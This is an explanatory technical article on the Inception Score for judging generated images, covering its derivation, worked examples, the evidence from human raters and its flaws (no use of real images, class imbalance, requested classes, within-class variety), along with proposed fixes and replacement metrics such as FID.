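# The flaws of the Inception Score and the move to metrics that compare real and generated images

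## The problem of judging generated images

The Inception Score rates how well a program generates images. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* as an automatic substitute for human judges. An image classifier labels a large batch of generated images, and the score is high when the classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary widely across the batch. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, reviewed more than two dozen such measures and called this one perhaps the most widely adopted. It also has documented faults, some of them severe, and several arise because the calculation uses no real images. The metrics that have largely replaced it compare generated images with real ones.

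Statisticians already had a standard way of grading a model of data, so it takes some explaining why anybody needed a score like this.

### What a generative model is for

A generative model learns from existing examples of some kind of data and then produces new ones. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes the aim as capturing the statistical structure of the data in a form that yields new, representative samples. For example, suppose the training data are photographs of animals and a quarter of them show birds. A good model's pictures should be able to pass for photographs, about a quarter of them should show birds, and the birds should differ in species, pose and background roughly as much as the photographed ones do. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) writes the unknown probability distribution of real images as p_r and the distribution of the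 model's outputs as p_g, so the goal is p_g ≈ p_r.

The Inception Score was developed for generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of generative model introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014). A GAN has two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise its output on real images and lower it on generated ones, and adjusting the generator to raise the discriminator's output on generated images. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They also proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this game has a single optimum, where the distribution of generated images, p_g, equals the distribution of real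 images, p_r, and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

The theoretical guarantee that a GAN's generator will learn to match the real data does not extend to actual networks, and training does not produce a usable measure of image quality. A GAN's training loss depends on how good its own discriminator is, so comparing the losses of two GANs reveals little about which makes better images. Salimans and colleagues gave this lack of an objective function as the reason GANs are hard to compare.

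GANs no longer lead the field. Diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it over many small steps, have dominated image generation since 2020, according to *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a benchmark paper that still reports the Inception Score. *LogicVal* (2026), a test of text-to-image systems, classes Qwen-Image as a diffusion model, but FLUX.1 as a flow-matching model and GPT Image as autoregressive. Flow matching is closely related to diffusion and learns to transport noise towards images, while an autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece. The difficulty of judging the output is much the same for all of these systems.

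### Likelihood and its limits

The standard way to evaluate a model of data is to measure how probable held-out real examples are under the model. For images, this means averaging the natural logarithm of the model's density p_g(x) over the held-out images x. This average log-likelihood is measured in nats. Much of its appeal is that, with enough held-out data, no model can score higher than the true distribution.

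A GAN's generator can draw samples, but it provides no way to compute p_g(x), the probability density the model assigns to an image x. Goodfellow and colleagues listed this among the main disadvantages of their own method. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) explains that a formula for the density would not solve the problem. The GANs in that paper mapped 10 or 50 random numbers to images of 784 pixels, and a fixed function of so few inputs can reach only a thin sheet inside the space of all possible images. The density is infinite on the sheet and zero everywhere else. A held-out image will almost certainly lie off the sheet, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity, however close it is to the sheet.

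The workarounds all blur the generated images with a little random noise so that the density is finite everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues used the Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each of many generated samples and scores real test images against the sum of the bumps. They warned that it does poorly in high dimensions. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) tested the estimate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A GAN scored 225 nats, real training images scored 243, and a crude model that outputs one of 10,000 cluster averages of the training images scored 313. Because the estimate can rank cluster averages above real images, it is not much use for choosing a model.

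Wu and colleagues did better with annealed importance sampling, a slower estimation method that was about a hundred times more accurate for most of their models. It showed large differences between models whose images look about equally good. Three GANs that generate digits, for example, had log-likelihoods of 329, 544 and 626 nats. Researchers can therefore estimate a likelihood for a GAN, though strictly the number describes the GAN plus the noise they added.

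Theis and colleagues argue that even if likelihood were easy to compute, it would be a poor guide to how the pictures look. They support this with two simple constructions. The first is a lookup table that stores the training images and outputs one at random, with noise too faint to notice. Its samples look excellent, but its average log-likelihood on unseen images is terrible because those images lie far from every stored one.

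The second construction shows the reverse, that a model with a high likelihood can produce bad images. A machine samples from an excellent model with density p(x) 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. Its density at any image x is at least 0.01 × p(x), so its log-likelihood is at least ln p(x) − ln 100. The noise therefore lowers the log-likelihood by at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats, per image. On 32 × 32 colour photographs, the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, so the machine would rank just behind the excellent model and ahead of nearly every other.

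Theis and colleagues argue that a metric should fit the application. Likelihood is informative about tasks such as filling in missing pixels. When the same model is given a real photograph with some pixels missing, it relies almost entirely on its good component to fill them in, because the white-noise component gives the visible pixels almost no probability. When the application is making images, they consider looking at samples a reasonable way to judge.

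A high likelihood doesn't guarantee a good image in trained models either. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, steered diffusion models towards the images they assign the highest density. This produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a simpler test, which kept the 10,000 images with the highest likelihood out of 12,000 generated. The ranking strongly favoured plain images with clean backgrounds, whatever their quality.

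Both of those results concern single images. A table in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) gives more direct evidence about whole models. It compares one diffusion method under two training weightings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The first weighting gives a far better likelihood (2.35 bits per dimension against 10.31), but the second gives samples closer to the real photographs (a Fréchet Inception Distance of 2.42 against 6.23). Lower is better on both measures. Choosing by likelihood would therefore select the weighting that produces worse samples.

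The remaining option is to judge the samples. Barratt and Sharma treat the generator as a black box, from which a judge can draw any number of images without assuming anything about how it works. This lets researchers apply the same test to a GAN, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model.

### Realism and variety

Each generated image should look real, and the images together should cover what the real data cover, in about the same proportions. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, defines the field as generating new images that look realistic and diverse. People are fairly good at judging realism but bad at judging variety, since variety is a property of thousands of images and a person looks at only a few. Borji points out that testing whether generated pictures can fool a person may favour models that concentrate on a limited part of the data. Salimans and colleagues found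 that human verdicts also change with the way researchers set up the task.

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few kinds of output and misses the rest of the data. (A mode is a peak of the distribution, loosely one kind of image.) For example, if a data set contains 1,000 photographs, with 250 each of cats, dogs, horses and birds, a generator might return 1,000 sharp, convincing cats, leaving three quarters of the real data with no counterpart. A second generator might return 250 of each animal, but give some of them five legs, a common fault in GANs of the time. Neither generator is obviously better, and ranking them by a single number requires weighing one failing against the other.

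Salimans and colleagues explain that a GAN's generator can collapse to near-identical images because the discriminator processes each image separately, so its signal doesn't push the generator's outputs apart. The outputs all drift towards whichever image currently looks most real to the discriminator, and once the discriminator learns to reject that image, they all move elsewhere. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs illustrates this with two-dimensional data that form several separate clusters. The generator cycles between the clusters and never covers them all at once.

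According to the same tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. Its example is a generator that makes many pictures of the same dog from different angles. Suppose a third generator returns 250 images of each animal, as it should, but all 250 dog images show the same dog. Counting the images of each species would not reveal the problem. The dog images lack within-class variety, which is how much images of the same class differ from one another. This is harder to measure than the number of classes.

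### The classifier as a measuring instrument

To check realism and variety automatically, a computer needs a way to tell what is in a picture. Raw pixels are a poor guide. Theis and colleagues found that shifting a small photograph by only two pixels could change which training image was its nearest neighbour. Salimans and colleagues used an image classifier instead.

The classifier is the Inception network, a neural network trained to predict the classes of photographs in ImageNet. This collection contains about 1.2 million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 classes, many of them specific, such as individual dog breeds. For an image x, the network outputs a label distribution p(y|x), a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each class y, that add up to 1. Averaging these lists over all the generated images gives the marginal label distribution p(y), which shows how the images are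 spread over the classes.

Before assigning labels, the network also computes a feature vector, a list of 2,048 numbers from its last pooling layer that describes the image. These numbers are harder to interpret than the labels, but images with similar content tend to have similar feature vectors, even when their pixels differ a good deal. The Inception Score uses only the labels, while later metrics use the feature vectors.

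Two quantities from information theory turn label distributions into scores. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

entropy of p = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the classes y

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and horse. For one picture it outputs 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a confident prediction of a cat. The entropy is −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.150, or about 0.39 nats. For another picture it outputs ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, complete indecision, and the entropy is ln 3, about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three classes. Full certainty would give zero, and with 1,000 classes the maximum is ln 1,000, about 6.91. Entropy does not depend on which class is most likely, so the same output would have an entropy of 0.39 even if the first picture showed a horse.

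The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The confident prediction above has a KL divergence of 0.70 nats from the undecided one. Swapping the two gives 0.93, so KL divergence depends on the order, unlike an ordinary distance. Salimans and colleagues wanted low entropy for each image and high entropy for the batch, and their score combines both goals in the average KL divergence between p(y|x) and p(y).

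Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in 2016. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature vectors of generated images with those of real ones. Barratt and Sharma published a detailed critique of the Inception Score in 2018.

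## How the Inception Score is calculated and what it measures

Salimans and colleagues combined their two goals, confident labels for each image and varied labels across the batch, in one formula:

IS = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

E_x is the average over the generated images x. An image adds most to this average when the network is confident about its label and that label is rare in the rest of the batch. If every image has the same label distribution, p(y) equals that distribution and all the divergences are zero.

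### The calculation, step by step

The usual procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate 50,000 images.
2. Run the Inception network on each image x and store its 1,000 probabilities, p(y|x).
3. Divide the images into ten splits of 5,000.
4. Average the 5,000 label distributions in a split to get that split's p(y).
5. Calculate the KL divergence of each image's p(y|x) from p(y), and average the 5,000 results.
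6. Raise e to the power of that average, which gives one score for the split.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the other splits, and report the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores.

After step 2 the images themselves play no further part. Everything else is arithmetic on a table with 50,000 rows and 1,000 columns.

Salimans and colleagues advised using a batch of about this size because part of the score measures variety. *inception_score.py*, a public copy of the scoring code, divides the images into ten splits by default, which is why papers publish results in a form such as 8.09 ± 0.07. The 0.07 is the spread among the ten splits of one generator's output. It doesn't include the variation from training the same generator again from a different random start. The number of splits also affects the score, because the code computes a new p(y) for each one.

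Salimans and colleagues added the exponential in step 6 only to make the values easier to compare. Barratt and Sharma consider it purely aesthetic and would drop it. Because of the exponential, adding 0.1 to the average KL divergence raises any score by about 10.5%, which is 0.2 points for a generator that scores 2 and 0.8 points for one that scores 8. A half-point gain therefore represents a larger change in the label distributions at low scores than at high ones.

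### The score as a difference between two entropies

Taking the logarithm of the score removes the exponential. Writing out the KL divergence then gives

ln IS = E_x [ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) ] − E_x [ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y) ]

with both sums running over the classes y. The sum in the left-hand bracket is minus the entropy of one image's label distribution. Its average over the images is −H(y|x), where H(y|x) denotes the average entropy of the label distributions. In the right-hand bracket, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so only p(y|x) needs averaging, and its average is p(y) by definition. That bracket becomes Σ p(y) ln p(y), or −H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the marginal label distribution. The result is

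ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

*A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to Online Selection and Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024), which still describes the score as a standard metric, also writes it in this form. The difference on the right, which equals the logarithm of the Inception Score, is the mutual information between the image and its predicted label, meaning the average amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. Someone guessing the label of a random image from the batch knows only p(y) before seeing it, so their uncertainty is H(y). After they run the network on the image, their remaining uncertainty is H(y|x) on average.

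It follows from this equation that the score lies between 1 and K, the number of classes. It is at least 1 because ln IS is an average of KL divergences, which cannot be negative. It is at most K because H(y) is at most ln K and H(y|x) cannot be negative. The Inception network has 1,000 classes, so the maximum is 1,000. A generator reaches it only if the network labels every image with complete certainty and uses all 1,000 labels equally often.

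K is the number of classes the network was trained to recognize, which can differ from the number in the data. Salimans and colleagues measured a score of 11.24 for real photographs from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A score above ten is possible because the network uses ImageNet's finer classes, so two CIFAR-10 dogs of different breeds can receive different labels.

The Inception Score can also be written as a ratio, e^H(y) divided by e^H(y|x). Raising e to the power of an entropy gives an effective number of outcomes. A fair six-sided die, for example, has an entropy of ln 6, and e^(ln 6) is 6. The numerator is the effective number of labels in the batch, and the denominator is the effective number in the network's prediction for a typical image. If a batch covers 100 labels evenly and the network typically spreads its prediction evenly over five of them, the score is 20.

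Bridle, Heading and MacKay's *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* proposed this quantity in the early 1990s, before GANs existed, as a way to train a classifier on unlabelled data. They wanted the classifier to be "firm but fair", meaning decisive about each input and even in its use of the classes. They also warned that a classifier can maximise the criterion by cutting the data into equal parts with hard boundaries, whether or not the parts correspond to anything natural. In their demonstration, a ten-class network trained on 30 points from a single round cluster still divided them into regions with roughly equal numbers of points.

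Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN discriminator to sort real images into K classes. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies with high certainty and that are spread equally over the classes. Salimans and colleagues described the Inception Score as closely related to this objective. They had less success using such an objective for training than for evaluation, and they warned that optimising the score directly produces adversarial examples, which are images that fool a classifier.

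The warning from Bridle and colleagues still applies to the Inception Score, although they adjusted the classifier on fixed data and the score uses a fixed classifier on varying images. Any set of images that the network labels confidently and evenly across classes will score highly, because H(y) and H(y|x) depend only on the label distribution the network predicts for each image.

### A worked example with three classes

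Suppose the classifier has only three classes, cat, dog and horse, so the score can range from 1 to 3. The table gives the entropies, in nats, and the score for five sets of generated images.

| Generated images | H(y) | H(y\|x) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each animal, every label certain | 1.10 | 0 | 3 |
| Equal numbers of each animal, every image labelled 0.8 for its own class and 0.1 for each of the others | 1.10 | 0.64 | 1.58 |
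| Equal numbers of cats and dogs, no horses, every label certain | 0.69 | 0 | 2 |
| Cats only, every label certain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Images the classifier cannot read, all labelled ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1 |

In the second row, the marginal distribution is ⅓ for each class because the three animals are equally common. For each image, the KL divergence from the marginal is 0.8 ln(0.8 / ⅓) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1 / ⅓), or 0.700 − 0.241, which is about 0.46. Every image has the same divergence, so the average is also 0.46, and the score is e^0.46, or about 1.58.

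The set in the second row scores below the one with no horses, even though it contains all three animals and the classifier labels every image correctly with 80% confidence. Spreading the other 20% of the probability over the wrong labels adds enough entropy to outweigh the benefit of including the third animal. In terms of the ratio, the classifier's predictions have an effective 1.89 labels per image, and 3 / 1.89 is 1.58.

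In the last two rows, one generator makes only clearly recognisable cats, and the other makes images the classifier cannot recognise. Both score 1 because every image has the same label distribution as its batch. Generators with different faults can also get similar scores above 1. If all three animals are equally common and the classifier gives each image a probability of 0.90 for its own class and 0.05 for each of the others, the score is 2.02, almost the same as for the generator with certain labels and no horses.

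Publishing H(y) and H(y|x) separately would distinguish these cases, but the two entropies are hard to interpret in practice. According to *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), the common understanding is that H(y) measures variety and should rise as a GAN trains, but in its CIFAR-10 experiments H(y) usually fell. The score can still rise when H(y) falls, provided H(y|x) falls by more. Bridle and colleagues had seen something similar in their training runs, where fairness usually declined as firmness increased.

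The same 2017 paper argues that the Inception Score works mainly as a measure of diversity. It simulated mode collapse by giving every point a label with complete certainty and then deleting classes at random. The score generally rose with the number of classes that remained. This supports the claim that the score detects missing classes, but the experiment held confidence at its maximum, so it could not show whether confidence matters. In the three-class example, confidence matters a lot. The paper's stronger argument is that low entropy has no demonstrated connection with image quality when the classifier was trained on a different data set.

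The Inception Score has a further limitation for generators that take a class as an instruction, as when a user asks for a horse. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) proved in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* that the score of such a generator is the product of two factors, each between 1 and K. The between-class factor measures how much the requested class reveals about the predicted label, and should be high. The within-class factor measures how much the predicted labels vary among images made for the same request. It should be low, but raising it increases the score when the other factor is unchanged.

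Suppose one generator returns a clear picture of whichever of the three animals the user requests. Its between-class factor is 3 and its within-class factor is 1. Another generator returns a clear picture of a random animal regardless of the request, so its between-class factor is 1 and its within-class factor is 3. The Inception Score is 3 for both, because it measures the spread of labels and not whether the images match the requests.

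### The original evidence from human raters

Salimans and colleagues first hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to distinguish real images from generated ones. The results depended on the annotators' motivation and the set-up of the task. They also changed drastically when the researchers told annotators about their mistakes, because this feedback made them better at spotting flaws. A generator could therefore look worse simply because its judges had more practice.

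The main test used CIFAR-10. The researchers showed annotators a mixture of half real images and half images generated by their best model. Annotators classified 78.7% of the images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated samples by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%. If annotators did equally well on the real images both times, this fall of 7.3 points would correspond to about 14.6 points on the generated images, since they made up half the mixture.

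This is evidence that, within one generator's output, images that score well tend to look more real to people. The effect is moderate, as annotators still did far better than chance on the selected images. It is also smaller than the difference between groups of judges. Salimans and colleagues could identify more than 95% of the images correctly, about 16 percentage points more than their annotators, who they suspected were unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or not motivated enough.

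The test also covers only part of what the score is for. The Inception Score is computed over a batch, so single images were presumably ranked by their individual KL divergences. Annotators who judge images one at a time can't tell whether the selected 1% are varied. Researchers went on to use the score to compare generators, but the experiment used images from only one, so it doesn't show that people would prefer images from the generator with the higher score.

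The other evidence comes from an ablation study, in which researchers remove components of a method to see what each contributes. Salimans and colleagues calculated the score for real CIFAR-10 images, for their full method and for five reduced versions, using 50,000 images for each.

| Images | IS |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.24 ± 0.12 |
| Full method | 8.09 ± 0.07 |
| Ordinary batch normalisation instead of virtual | 7.54 ± 0.07 |
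| No class labels, historical averaging added | 6.86 ± 0.06 |
| No label smoothing | 6.83 ± 0.06 |
| No class labels | 4.36 ± 0.04 |
| No minibatch features | 3.87 ± 0.03 |

Most of these components are meant to stabilise training. Virtual batch normalisation rescales signals inside the generator using a fixed reference batch of images. Label smoothing gives the discriminator a target such as 0.9 instead of 1 for real images, and historical averaging discourages the networks' parameters from moving far from their past average. Minibatch features address collapse directly by letting the discriminator compare each image with others in the same batch. The generator trained without minibatch features had the lowest score, and Salimans and colleagues reported that every model that even partially collapsed scored relatively low.

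The score ranks real photographs highest and the collapsed generator lowest, as a useful measure should. It even has an advantage over human raters in detecting collapse, because they see too few images to judge variety. The evidence is weaker in the middle of the table, where the gap between 6.86 and 6.83 is smaller than the spread among splits. All the generated images also come from versions of one GAN on one data set, so the table doesn't show how well the score compares unrelated models.

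Salimans and colleagues wrote that the score correlates very well with human judgment and let them avoid relying on human evaluations. They did not publish a correlation coefficient or human ratings for the five reduced versions of their model. For those versions, their evidence is their own opinion that the scores match how good the images look.

The effect of class labels shows why independent ratings would have helped. With labels, the discriminator learns to name the object in a real image as well as to tell real images from generated ones. Removing the labels cut the score from 8.09 to 4.36. Salimans and colleagues found that annotators also judged image quality to be better with labels, and suggested that human vision is strongly attuned to features that reveal an object's class. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, which published the paper, recommended acceptance but cited this explanation as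 an example of a strong statement that the work did not necessarily support.

At least some of the rise in the score may come from training the discriminator to recognise classes. This pushes the generator towards images that are easy to classify, and the Inception Score measures how easily a network classifies images. The score would probably go up even if people saw no improvement. Human ratings of each version could have separated this effect from a visible improvement in the images.

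Barratt and Sharma criticize the Inception Score severely, but they do not dispute that it tracks human judgment over a significant range of its use. A later paper, *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (Kolchinski, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), describes the score as one of several heuristics that do not correlate well with human judgment. The researchers trained a model to predict human ratings of realism, and it reached 66% accuracy. Human raters agreed with each other at the same rate, so human judgment is itself a noisy standard.

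In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects* (2024), the score correlated negatively with human ratings. Satellite pictures of rare objects are very different from the ImageNet photographs used to train the Inception network, so this result may not apply to ordinary photographs. But it shows that the score can agree with human raters on CIFAR-10 and disagree with them on other kinds of images.

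### Practical advantages and the "rough guide"

The Inception Score spread quickly because it is easy to compute. A researcher needs only a pretrained network and a batch of generated samples, and can recompute the score throughout training without hiring human raters. It also needs no reference set, so researchers can score a generator without choosing, storing or sharing real photographs.

The Inception Score also gives a single number, so *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) could list more than a dozen published CIFAR-10 scores from different research groups in one table, ranging from 5.34 to 8.87. The table makes progress easy to follow, but it can also lead readers to draw comparisons that the scores don't justify. For example, two neighbouring entries are 7.86 ± 0.07 and 7.90 ± 0.09, which are too close to establish that one method is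 better.

Salimans and colleagues claimed less for the score than many of its later users did. They recommended it as "a rough guide to evaluate models that were trained via some independent criterion". Its reliability depends on how similar the models are, and *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Betzalel, Penso and colleagues, 2022) tested this experimentally.

Betzalel and colleagues needed data whose true distribution was known, and the true distribution of natural photographs is not. They therefore took 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model that can calculate the exact probability of any image it generates, and treated these as the real data. They trained several other models on 70,000 of the images and saved each one every five epochs (passes through the training data). They could calculate or closely estimate likelihoods for all of these models, which let them estimate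 the KL divergence between the true distribution and each model's distribution. They then checked whether the Inception Score ranked the models in the same order as the KL divergence did.

The Inception Score correlated well with the KL divergence across the whole range of models, from weak to strong. The two agreed much less for models between 15 and 45 epochs of training, which were closer in quality. The researchers measured this agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The Inception Score had a τ of 0.59, meaning it ordered about four in five pairs the same way as the KL divergence. The Fréchet Inception Distance had a τ of 0.70.

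The Inception Score isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the KL divergence, because a model's likelihood can be a poor guide to how its images look. The experiment also had to leave out GANs, which don't provide likelihoods. The score's instability is a stronger reason to doubt it. Between saved versions of a model, the Inception Score could change a great deal while the KL divergence hardly changed, even when the researchers measured the divergence in the reverse direction. Betzalel and colleagues concluded that the score captures broad trends but is unsuitable for fine comparisons, and they recommended that researchers stop using it.

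## What the score misses by never using real images

The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) points out that the Inception Score uses only generated images, so it cannot measure the gap between them and real ones. The score's maximum also does not depend on the data, whereas average log-likelihood is highest for the true distribution. A perfect score requires the classifier to be certain of every image's label and the labels to be spread evenly across classes. Sets of real photographs rarely meet both conditions, so a generator can outscore its own training data by producing images that are less like it.

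### Real data can score worse than bad imitations

Barratt and Sharma demonstrate this with single numbers instead of images. The numbers come from two equally common classes. Class 0 follows the normal distribution N(−1, 2), centred on −1, and class 1 follows N(1, 2), centred on 1. The figures below are calculated with 2 as the variance, which gives each class a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the two overlap heavily.

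The best possible classifier for these data, which stands in for the Inception network, gives a number x the probability

p(class 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At x = 0, the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. At x = 1, the centre of class 1, the probability of class 1 is only 73%, because class 0 also produces many numbers near 1. At x = 5 it is 99.3%, and it keeps rising at larger values of x, where real data hardly ever occurs. With two classes, the score can range from 1 to 2.

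| Generator | IS |
|---|---|
| The true distribution | 1.22 |
| Normal distribution centred on 0, variance 20 | 1.5 |
| Uniform distribution from −100 to 100 | 1.97 |
| Only the numbers −10 and 10, equally often | 1.999 |

The true distribution gets the lowest score of the four generators. All four produce the two labels equally often, so H(y) is always ln 2 and the scores differ only because of H(y|x). For the uniform distribution, the classifier is uncertain only about the few numbers near zero, so H(y|x) averages 0.016 nats, compared with about 0.49 for the true data. Fewer than one in a billion numbers in the true data lie beyond −10 or 10, yet a generator that outputs only those two values gets almost the maximum score. Barratt and Sharma point out that a generator would score highest by sending its outputs to minus and plus infinity.

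The true distribution scores lower because some real examples are ambiguous, such as a number near zero that could have come from either class. Photographs can be ambiguous too. Some real pictures of dogs show only a tail behind a sofa, and a faithful generator has to produce such pictures about as often as they occur. Each one raises H(y|x), which lowers the score.

A generator can score higher than a validation set (real images held back from training), as Barratt and Sharma's example and the ImageNet results below show. Yet elsewhere in the same note, Barratt and Sharma suggest that the validation set's score is in some sense an upper bound on what a generator can achieve.

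### Class frequencies

The score is also higher when the generated labels are evenly spread, even if the labels in the data are not. Suppose 90% of the photographs in a data set show dogs and 10% show cats, and a two-class classifier labels every image with certainty. A generator that reproduces these proportions has H(y) = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325, and a score of e^0.325, or 1.38. A generator that makes equal numbers of dogs and cats scores 2, although it produces cats five times as often as they appear in the data.

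The score doesn't check whether generated images match the class proportions of the real ones. This matters little for generators trained on ImageNet, whose classes are roughly similar in size, though Barratt and Sharma note some skew. It matters more for data sets with rare classes, where getting the proportions right may be the hard part.

Che and colleagues proposed a repair in 2016, the MODE score, which brings in p_train(y), the average label distribution of the training images:

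MODE = exp( E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p_train(y) ) ] − KL( p(y) ‖ p_train(y) ) )

The first term compares each generated image with the training data's label frequencies instead of the batch's own. The second is a penalty for a batch whose frequencies differ from those of the training data. It looks like a sensible correction, but Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D_r(x)) Alternative*, proved that it changes nothing. Writing out the two terms gives

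E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p_train(y) ) ] = −H(y|x) − Σ p(y) ln p_train(y)

KL( p(y) ‖ p_train(y) ) = −H(y) − Σ p(y) ln p_train(y)

The sum containing p_train is the same in both lines, because averaging p(y|x) over the images gives p(y). Subtracting the second line from the first cancels it and leaves H(y) − H(y|x), the logarithm of the Inception Score. In the dogs-and-cats example, the even generator has a first term of 1.204 and a penalty of 0.511. The difference is 0.693, or ln 2, so its MODE score is 2, the same as its Inception Score.

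Zhou and colleagues proposed the AM score instead, which swaps the two distributions inside each KL divergence:

AM = E_x [ KL( p_train(y) ‖ p(y|x) ) ] − KL( p_train(y) ‖ p(y) )

The training frequencies no longer cancel. The first term, which Zhou and colleagues meant to reward confident labels, is large when individual images have label distributions far from p_train. The second term is smallest when the batch has the same label frequencies as the training data, which is the intended correction.

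With unequal classes, however, the first term also rewards extra cats, because an image the classifier confidently labels a cat is much further from a split of 90% dogs and 10% cats than one it confidently labels a dog. Suppose the classifier is 99% sure of each image (complete certainty would make the score infinite). The faithful generator then gets an AM score of 0.51 and the even generator gets 1.61. Higher is better, so the AM score wrongly ranks the even generator above the faithful one, as the Inception Score does.

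Zhou and colleagues tested their score on CIFAR-10, where this problem cannot appear because the ten classes are equally common. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the part of the score that tracks label frequencies improved steadily as a GAN trained, while H(y) from the Inception network kept oscillating. Their score is an improvement for balanced data, but a safer formula for unbalanced data is KL( p_train(y) ‖ p(y) ) + H(y|x), where lower is better. It gives the faithful generator 0.06 and the even one 0.42.

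### Requested classes

The Inception Score also doesn't measure whether an image matches the user's request. A generator that returns dogs when asked for cats, and cats when asked for dogs, scores the same as one that returns the right animal.

Benny and colleagues used real images of handwritten digits to simulate generators that produce images of the wrong class. They kept the images fixed and shuffled the requested labels for a growing share of them. The Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance both stayed flat because neither metric uses the requested labels.

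Their two conditional variants, whose product is the Inception Score, did respond. To calculate the between-class factor, they average the label distributions of all the images made for one request c, which gives p(y|c), and then compute an Inception Score on these averages:

between-class factor = exp( E_c [ KL( p(y|c) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

The within-class factor measures how far the individual images for a request stray from that average:

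within-class factor = exp( E_c E_x [ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|c) ) ] )

As the shuffling increased, the between-class factor fell and the within-class factor rose to compensate, which is why their product did not move.

The same thing happens with trained generators. Benny and colleagues compared four GANs on CIFAR-10, using a classifier trained on that data set, and asked 20 people who knew the field to rate from 1 to 10 how well the images matched their classes. CGAN and ACGAN are standard ways of giving a GAN class labels. InfoGAN discovers the categories from unlabelled images. SGAN was not designed to generate images of a requested class, so the researchers adapted it.

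| Images | IS | Between-class factor | Within-class factor | Classifier agrees with request | Human rating of class match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 8.45 | 7.41 | 1.14 | 91% | – |
| CGAN | 7.10 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 70% | 7.0 |
| ACGAN | 7.01 | 6.36 | 1.10 | 75% | 8.0 |
| SGAN | 6.84 | 2.71 | 2.52 | 11% | 2.5 |
| InfoGAN | 6.52 | 3.25 | 2.01 | 66% | 4.2 |

SGAN's Inception Score is nearly as high as those of the two best models, but SGAN almost completely ignores which class it is told to generate. Its agreement with the requested class is close to the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. In this small test of four models, the between-class factor ranks the models in the same order as the human ratings, while the Inception Score gets the order wrong at both the top and the bottom.

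The between-class factor measures how much the requested class reveals about the predicted label, so it penalizes random errors but not a consistent swap of cats and dogs. Checking the predicted label against the request would detect the swap. So would comparing the images generated for each class with real images of that class. Benny and colleagues proposed a class-by-class version of the Fréchet Inception Distance that makes this comparison, but their conditional Inception Scores cannot make it because they use no real images.

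### Variety within a class

A generator that only ever produced one clear picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, whether memorised or invented, would score 1,000, the maximum. *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (Lesort, Stoian and colleagues, 2018) makes this point, and *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (Ben-Yosef and Weinshall, 2018) lists the same problem among the score's drawbacks.

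The score often rises when a generator loses variety. Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses, and the three-class classifier is used to score them. Half of the pictures are plain portraits that the classifier labels with certainty. The other half show unusual poses, which the classifier labels 0.8 for the right animal and 0.1 for each of the others. The score is 2.18, but it rises to 3 if the generator stops making unusual poses. Dropping the images that are hard to recognise always raises the score, provided that the classes stay balanced.

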